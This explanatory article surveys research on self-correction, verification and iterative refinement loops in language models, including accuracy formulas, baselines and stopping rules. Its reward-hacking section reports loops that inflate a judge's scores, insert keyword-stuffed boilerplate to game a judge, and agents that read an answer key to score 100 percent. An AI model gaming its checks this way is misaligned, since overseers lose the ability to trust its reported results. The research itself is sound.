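Developers of reasoning models took a simpler route and rewarded only the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, except that using the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. For each question, the model writes 16 solutions. If $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, training strengthens or weakens that solution in proportion to

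$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all 16 solutions use the required format and 4 are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The rewards don't depend on the content of the reasoning, so the model isn't penalized for trying an approach and dropping it. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its solutions grew much longer. It also suddenly began using "wait" more often as it reconsidered its steps, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

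The word "wait" in a model's output is poor evidence that reinforcement learning teaches revision. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 training runs on models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the models still almost never used the word. Models mostly learn it from training data that contains written reasoning, which supports Tsui's explanation for the small blind spot in reasoning models.

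Reinforcement learning can change when a model writes "wait". Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3, a fully open model, partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. After training, the model wrote "wait" following 73.7 percent of the faulty solutions, up from 47.1 percent. The rate for solutions without an error also rose, from 19.9 to 25.4 percent. These counts don't measure revision itself, because a model can reconsider a step without writing "wait".

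### How often reflection changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured revision more directly. They collected 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer. Over 90 percent of the later reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

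These figures leave out errors that a model fixes before its first complete answer, and much of the useful revision may happen at that stage. The 2 percent is also a share of all reflections, most of which followed right answers, so it doesn't measure how often reflection corrects a wrong answer.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after an answer had appeared once, twice, and so on up to six times, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on solutions with the most reflection had final accuracy 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions with the least. Almost all of this gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. The models evidently learned to solve problems better from examples full of checking, but hardly learned to correct wrong answers.

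When small models change approach mid-solution, their answers are more often wrong. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found such changes in 6.31 percent of more than a million solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B was right 28.2 percent of the time when it changed approach and 66.1 percent when it didn't. Hard problems explain part of such gaps, because they cause both changes and errors. For a smaller Qwen model, comparing solutions to the same problem reduced the gap from 18 points to about 8. The rest may be because a model has more reason to change approach when its solution is already going wrong.

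Prompting that smaller model to make a second pass with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider" worked better, raising its mathematics accuracy from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. By the published counts, the second pass corrected about 23 percent of the wrong answers and made about 23 percent of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

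### Visible errors and doubt

A model can correct itself because it has run into a contradiction or a failed check, or because it doubts a step that looks fine. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, used GPT-5 to separate the two in mathematics solutions that took a wrong path and still reached the right answer. Six models without reasoning training corrected themselves in fewer than 1 percent of 4,800 solutions, nearly always after a visible error. The reasoning models did so far more often:

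| Reasoning model | Successful corrections | After a visible error | From doubt alone | Doubts that fell on a wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 755 | 76.3% | 23.7% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 622 | 77.8% | 22.2% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 731 | 65.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 680 | 69.3% | 30.7% | 23.9% |

On average, only 24.4 percent of the doubts were about a path that was actually wrong. A false alarm does little harm if the model rechecks the step and keeps it, as most of the reflections in Kang and colleagues' study did. Doubt can also catch errors that cause no contradiction, which a model will miss if it rechecks only after a visible failure.

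To test whether expressing doubt helps, Kim, Luo and colleagues cut off failed solutions partway, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. This corrected around 15 percent of them. Continuing from the same point without the phrase also corrected some solutions cut early, but almost none cut at 90 percent of their length. Like Tsui's test of "Wait", this one included only wrong solutions, so it doesn't measure how often such a phrase turns a correct solution into a wrong one.

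They also fine-tuned models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written under an instruction not to express doubt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0 to 43.3 percent, or from 24 correct answers to 13. The instruction may have removed useful checking along with the expressions of doubt, so the drop doesn't prove that the words themselves matter.

### Reinforcement learning in Korean

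Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model at least sometimes does. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at this in Korean, in which the models they studied reason less well than in English. They trained three models with rewards for right answers and correct format, then gave them wrong solutions to 100 school problems and 100 competition problems in Korean. The table shows how often each model found and corrected the mistake:

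| Model | School, reinforcement learning only | School, tuned first | Competition, reinforcement learning only | Competition, tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 53% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 4% | 29% | 68% |

The tuning changed about 100 *neurons* (individual units inside the model) that matter most for processing Korean. Kim, Lee and colleagues believe that the early layers of these models translate Korean into something close to English, and that this translation works badly for mathematics. Switching off 100 such neurons in Llama's early layers cut its success rate at self-correction in Korean from 34.7 to 8.8 percent, while switching off random ones made almost no difference.

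They conclude that a model needs sound reasoning in a language before reinforcement learning can bring out self-correction. But the tuning examples were solutions in which a mistake gets corrected and the text moves from English, through a mixture, to Korean, so the tuned models had seen self-correction as well as Korean reasoning. Other ways of tuning on the same examples produced less self-correction after reinforcement learning, so the examples alone don't explain the result. Tuning on Korean solutions without corrections would separate the effect of learning to reason in Korean from the effect of seeing self-correction.

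### Training the checker as well

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't work for proofs, because the reasoning itself has to be judged. It also doesn't teach a model to judge its own work reliably, and DeepSeek-R1 still made many good answers worse on RefineBench. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a *verifier* alongside the model that writes proofs. The verifier lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

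The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on expert ratings of the verifier's reports, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed equally accurate. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they aren't an independent measure of the improvement.

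The model that writes the proof must also assess it. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the writer's own score and $m$ the rating of its self-assessment, the reward is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

With a perfect rating for an honest self-assessment, this works out as follows:

| Proof | Writer's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
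| Minor gaps | Correct | At most 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

The reward is always higher for reporting a fault than for not reporting it, and highest for fixing it. Before this training, the proof-writing model tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

As the writer improves, its errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times on each new proof, then use repeated meta-checks to confirm or reject the faults it reports. A proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed reports support, or a 1 if no report is confirmed. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. This works because confirming a named fault is easier than finding one, much as Fox and colleagues found with facts missing from clinical notes. In the last two rounds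 of training, the process completely replaced human labelling.

For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs, checks each one 64 times and rewrites the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as did loops around models not trained this way. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

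### Critiques as training data and as help for people

A loop can also produce better examples for training a model that won't use the loop. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a model requests designed to draw out harmful replies. The model criticised each reply against a principle from a written list and rewrote it, over several rounds. Fine-tuning on the rewrites then taught a model to give the better reply on its first attempt. Imitation suits this purpose because the model doesn't need to learn to revise. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models produced about equally harmless rewrites without critiques.

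Anthropic still uses a descendant of this method. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), it says that Claude uses a much longer document to write training examples and rank possible replies, but it doesn't say how many of the examples come from critique and revision. DeepSeek also used refinement to prepare training data. An earlier model revised its proofs over several rounds, and experts then scored them for DeepSeek's first verifier.

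Critiques can also help people find flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who didn't. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques left out. DeepSeek also used its verifier at first to point out possible faults to the experts who were scoring proofs, before the meta-checks replaced the experts' scoring.

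## Measuring the gain and deciding when to stop

Even with a model trained to revise, someone has to decide how many rounds to run and whether the result justifies the extra computation. The repair and damage rates from a single round give a first estimate of what further rounds would do.

### Accuracy after many rounds

Again let $a$ be the accuracy before a round, $r$ the repair rate and $d$ the damage rate. Accuracy after the round is then

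$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)r$$

Accuracy stops changing when the round spoils as many answers as it repairs, so that $ad = (1-a)r$. Solving for $a$ gives the level that accuracy tends to:

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+d}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by $1-r-d$. Starting from $a_0$, accuracy after $t$ rounds is therefore

$$a_t = a^* - (1-r-d)^t\,(a^* - a_0)$$

The starting accuracy doesn't affect the limit. It only determines whether the loop climbs towards the limit or falls to it.

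Yang and colleagues published this result in 2025 in a slightly different form, with a "confidence level" equal to $1-d$ and a "critique score" equal to $r$. They estimated both from one round of revision, then compared the predicted curve with the results of five actual rounds. They tested only some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets. The curves match closely by eye, but the paper doesn't report the size of the error. In another test, they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values between 0 and 100 percent, and its accuracy settled at the same level each time.

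The limit can also be lower than the starting accuracy. When the revision prompt was "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics fell with each round towards a limit below its starting point.

### Two worked cases

Stav and colleagues counted the outcomes needed to calculate the limit for two of their tests on BBEH, the collection of hard reasoning tasks. The first four rows are percentages of all answers.

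| | Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple choice | Mistral Large, open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 12.75 | 12.7 |
| Right to wrong | 13.25 | 4.1 |
| Both right | 21.75 | 12.9 |
| Both wrong | 52.25 | 70.2 |
| Repair rate | 12.75 / 65.0 = 0.196 | 12.7 / 82.9 = 0.153 |
| Damage rate | 13.25 / 35.0 = 0.379 | 4.1 / 17.0 = 0.241 |
| Limit | 34.1% | 38.8% |

Stav and colleagues ran only one round, so everything after the first round in the next table is a projection:

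| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 34.3% | 34.2% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Large | 17.0% | 25.6% | 30.8% | 34.0% | 37.1% | 38.8% |

Mistral fixes a smaller share of its errors than Claude does, but it gains far more because it starts well below its limit. Claude starts just above its limit, so more rounds don't improve its results.

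After Claude's accuracy levelled off at its limit, each round would still change about 13 percent of all answers from right to wrong and another 13 percent from wrong to right. If someone receives only one of those answers, whether it is right would depend on when the loop stopped.

### Why constant rates are an idealisation

The formula assumes that $r$ and $d$ stay the same in every round. They usually won't, because the easiest errors tend to get fixed first. Suppose that 40 of 100 wrong answers come from slips, half of which the model repairs each round, and the other 60 come from misunderstandings that it never repairs. The first round fixes 20 answers, a repair rate of 20 percent. The second fixes 10 of the remaining 80, or 12.5 percent, and the third 5 of 70, or 7 percent. With no damage, the formula gives a limit of 100 percent, but those 60 answers will stay wrong however long the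 loop runs.

In Claude Haiku's results on logical formulas, for example, the first round changed no right answers to wrong ones, so the formula predicts that the model would eventually solve every problem, including those it had already failed twice.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the rates stayed constant, but reported the result only for Llama3-8B. Their loop also showed the model only its latest answer. If the model sees all its earlier drafts, as in Self-Refine, the rates may change between rounds even for a single question. *MarkovScale* (2026), which models repeated revision the same way, calls the two-state model a deliberate simplification.

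Rates measured on one mix of tasks can also give poor predictions for another. Reitich estimated them on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, for a model that solved each problem again after seeing another model's solution. The predicted accuracy was off by an average of 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same, and by 7.1 points when all the problems came from one level. Using separate rates for each level cut the 7.1-point error to 3.8. The rates can also change with the prompt. When a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included material from a second model.

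Real loops can also peak and then decline, which can't happen with constant rates when $r+d$ is below 1. *GIER* (2025) describes a loop in which the model looks for gaps in its own reasoning. On a test of scientific claims, its recall of the supporting evidence rose by 8.3, 5.4, 1.7 and 0.1 percent in the first four rounds, then fell by 0.9 percent in the fifth. On questions about privacy policies, recall rose in every round while precision fell. The limit is therefore most useful as a quick warning that a loop has little room to improve, and anyone running several rounds should measure each one.

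### Equal-budget baselines

Extra computation can raise accuracy by itself, so a fair test compares the loop with an *equal-budget baseline*, a simpler method given the same amount of computation. When answers are short, the usual baseline samples several independently and picks the most common one.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made this comparison with three small Qwen2.5 models and 150 questions from each of two mathematics collections. The budget was the number of tokens generated, including critiques and discarded drafts. Self-Refine ran three rounds of critique and rewriting, or seven calls:

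| Model and questions | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school mathematics | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, competition mathematics | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, school mathematics | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, competition mathematics | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, school mathematics | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, competition mathematics | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

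In five of the six tests, accuracy was exactly the same with seven calls as with one. Across all 36 comparisons with voting, which included debate and other methods, the alternative was reliably worse in ten and reliably better in none.

Mirzaei also tested best-of-several, in which the model picks one of its own eight answers. Taking the most common of the same eight answers scored 5.3 to 17.3 points higher for the two smaller models. The smallest model picked the first answer about three-quarters of the time. For the 7B model, the gap was only 1.3 to 2.0 points and may be due to chance, so larger models could well choose better than a vote, though Mirzaei didn't test any.

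### Revision against parallel sampling

Results on stronger models conflict. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared independent solutions with chains in which each solution is a revision of the last. For the same number of solutions, independent ones did better on both competition mathematics and programming, even when the revising model received error messages from failed tests.

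They looked for the cause by elimination. Applying the same voting or selection method to the revised solutions at best narrowed the gap. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt didn't lower accuracy, so longer prompts weren't the cause either. The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. Revised solutions were much more alike than independent ones, and the models reasoned for less time when they could see an earlier attempt. In one chain, the seventh and eighth solutions repeated the same flawed argument and both gave 147, when the correct answer was 735. The shorter reasoning also means that the two methods didn't use the same number of tokens, which favours independent sampling.

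In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) found the opposite. Revision beat independent sampling in 43 of 45 comparisons at matched token budgets. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where a large Qwen3 model scored 76.7 percent with revision and 30.0 percent with independent sampling. But they capped each attempt at 4,096 tokens, and hard competition problems can need much more. An independent attempt that reaches the cap is lost, whereas a chain of revisions can continue from where it stopped. This would explain why revision's advantage for the same model was only about 12 points on science questions. Gu and colleagues set no such limit, so the two studies may largely be measuring different things.

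A loop can also combine refinement with voting. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions, refined each through four rounds and then took a vote. A 1.5B Qwen model scored 58.0 percent on a set of competition problems, compared with 29.4 percent for a vote among eight unrefined solutions. But each refined solution took 13 calls instead of one, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets weren't equal. Much of the gain could also come from a weak baseline. In Mirzaei's test, a 1.5B Qwen model reached 55.8 percent on a sample of the same problems with only a vote among 16 solutions, although the model versions and prompts may have differed.

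Training can change the result. With a model trained by the *PAG* method to judge and revise its own work, generating eight answers and revising each one once scored higher on the same collection than a vote with four times the budget.

### Better prompts and smaller pieces

Majority voting doesn't work for long texts such as reports, so the alternatives to a refinement loop are to choose the best of several drafts, write a better first prompt or split the input. In Huang and colleagues' word-list experiment, adding one instruction to the prompt helped more than the loop did.

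Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, provide a test of splitting. They had GPT-4o rewrite 20 German hospital discharge summaries in plain language, once from the full text and once section by section in a single chat. Twelve doctors rated the results, giving 60 ratings for each method:

| | Full text | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
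| Rated complete | 47 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Rated correct | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Rated understandable for patients | 53 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Median length | 381.5 words | 866 words |

Completeness rose without any check or revision, but the difference was just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.055). The new texts were also more than twice as long, and a longer text can cover more. Three more ratings out of 60 fell short on correctness, which could easily be chance.

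Writing the four sections separately took four calls, about as many as a loop that drafts, checks, rewrites and checks again. When a loop is meant to recover missing content, we should therefore credit the feedback only if the loop beats section-by-section writing at the same length.

### How a loop learns to please its judge

If a judge scores each draft and the model revises to raise the score, the score can improve while the text doesn't. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports it in a loop that edited 23 college application essays. The same model revised and scored the essays for five rounds, using a rubric for grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human annotators scored each essay with the same rubric, and none saw more than one version of the same essay.

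With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only part of the rubric where both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the annotators' scores were still rising at the end.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay in a separate session, without the earlier drafts and feedback. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model could judge the essays reasonably well outside the loop. The inflation was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when they shared more of them. When one saw more than the other, the inflation was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.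 Scoring the final draft in a fresh session is an easy precaution, but the judge is still the same model and may miss the same flaws.

Newer loops show cruder versions of the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote an agent's prompt to improve it. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the loop added an instruction to begin every explanation with a meaningless stock passage full of them, and the score rose. In other runs, agents found and read the answer key and scored 100 percent on six sets of tests, where runs without the key scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80 percent of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54.

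Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that selecting among finished outputs can exploit a judge's mistakes even when the model doesn't adapt to the judge. Suppose ten drafts are equally good, and the judge's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The judge will overrate the highest-scoring draft by about 1.5 points on average. A loop that keeps that draft will appear to have improved the text when it hasn't.

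The measure that steers a loop should not also grade it. In the health-text experiment, for example, a loop steered by word overlap could raise its score by restoring jargon. The final grade should come from something the loop never used, such as hidden tests, unseen questions or readers who don't know which version they are reading.

### Stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds, which makes the cost predictable. Most published gains come early, so two or three rounds is a sensible maximum without better evidence. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that quality gains shrank with each round for all three models tested, while cost grew at a steady rate. Stopping at a threshold chosen to balance quality gains against cost did better than using a fixed number of rounds.

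The accuracy formula also gives a rule for a single draft. If $p$ is the chance that the draft is already right, another round helps on average only if $(1-p)r$ is greater than $pd$, which means that

$$p < \frac{r}{r+d}$$

With Mistral's rates on open answers, revision is worthwhile only for drafts with less than a 39 percent chance of being right. This assumes the rates are the same for strong and weak drafts. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) warns that a small error in the estimated rates can reverse the decision, so that a loop continues when it should stop. It recommends a cautious default when the evidence is weak.

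Letting *the model decide* when to stop takes little extra computation, but the model may never choose to continue. Reflexion retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. In Mirzaei's test, the smallest model judged every answer correct, so the loop never ran, and the output didn't show this. *TUMIX* (2025), a system in which several agents share their answers, requires at least two rounds before a model may end the process. This rule worked better than stopping when the majority answer stayed the same or when confidence was high.

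A loop can also stop when a check finds no new faults, but a weak check lets many faulty drafts pass. Suppose 30 percent of drafts have a serious omission, and the check flags 40 percent of those and 5 percent of the drafts without one. About 21 percent of the drafts that pass still have the omission.

A related rule is to stop when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that when scientific abstracts were repeatedly refined, most of the edits came in the first few rounds, after which the text settled. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) compares the meaning of successive drafts and stops after several rounds with little change. The paper withdraws the project's earlier claim that the drafts were mathematically guaranteed to converge. Such rules save money on pointless rounds, but a stable text can still be wrong, as with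 the two solutions that both gave 147.

### Keeping the best version

All of these rules can stop at a draft worse than an earlier one. A loop with *rollback* saves every version and returns to an earlier one when a revision makes the draft worse. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes such a loop built around GPT-4. The system estimates how faulty each answer is from the agreement among five fresh solutions, the model's stated confidence and a check of each reasoning step. It undoes a revision that raises this estimate by more than 0.1 and stops when the estimate barely changes. If the answer returns to what it was two rounds before, the system picks the version with the lowest estimate.

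On 440 reasoning tasks, accuracy was 79.8 percent with rollback and 77.1 percent without it, a difference of about 12 tasks. Accuracy was 73.4 percent with one round, 78.2 with two, 79.8 with three and 79.6 with four. Wu and colleagues also report that rollback roughly halved the share of tasks on which a correction made things worse, from 15.6 to 8.2 percent. But they measured this with the same fault estimate that triggers the rollback, so the accuracy figures are better evidence. A vote among five answers scored 67.5 percent, but the full system used much more computation because it draws five new solutions every time it checks a draft.

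Rollback is only as reliable as the score used to choose the version. It is safe when the score comes from a complete set of tests, because the loop can't lose a program that passed. If a judge scores the drafts, rollback can select the one the judge overrated most. For long texts, it is better to check each version against a list of required content, because the loop can then reject any revision that drops an item the previous version had.

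### Testing a loop before use

1. Collect tasks like the ones the loop will face, and set half of them aside. With 150 questions, Mirzaei could reliably detect differences of about five or six points, so detecting a two-point gain would take around 1,000.
2. Choose the final measure before running anything, and keep it out of the loop. For long texts, include a list of required content and some human readers.
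3. Write the best first prompt you can, with every known requirement in it.
4. Run the loop on the first half, saving every version and the tokens used.
5. Score every version and count repairs and damage separately in each round. For long texts, count the content recovered and lost, and compare lengths.
6. Give the same budget to simpler methods: a vote for short answers, and the best of several drafts or a split input for long ones.
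7. Pick the number of rounds, the stopping rule and the rollback rule from these results, then test that one setup against the best simple method on the tasks you set aside.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompts or the kind of task changes.
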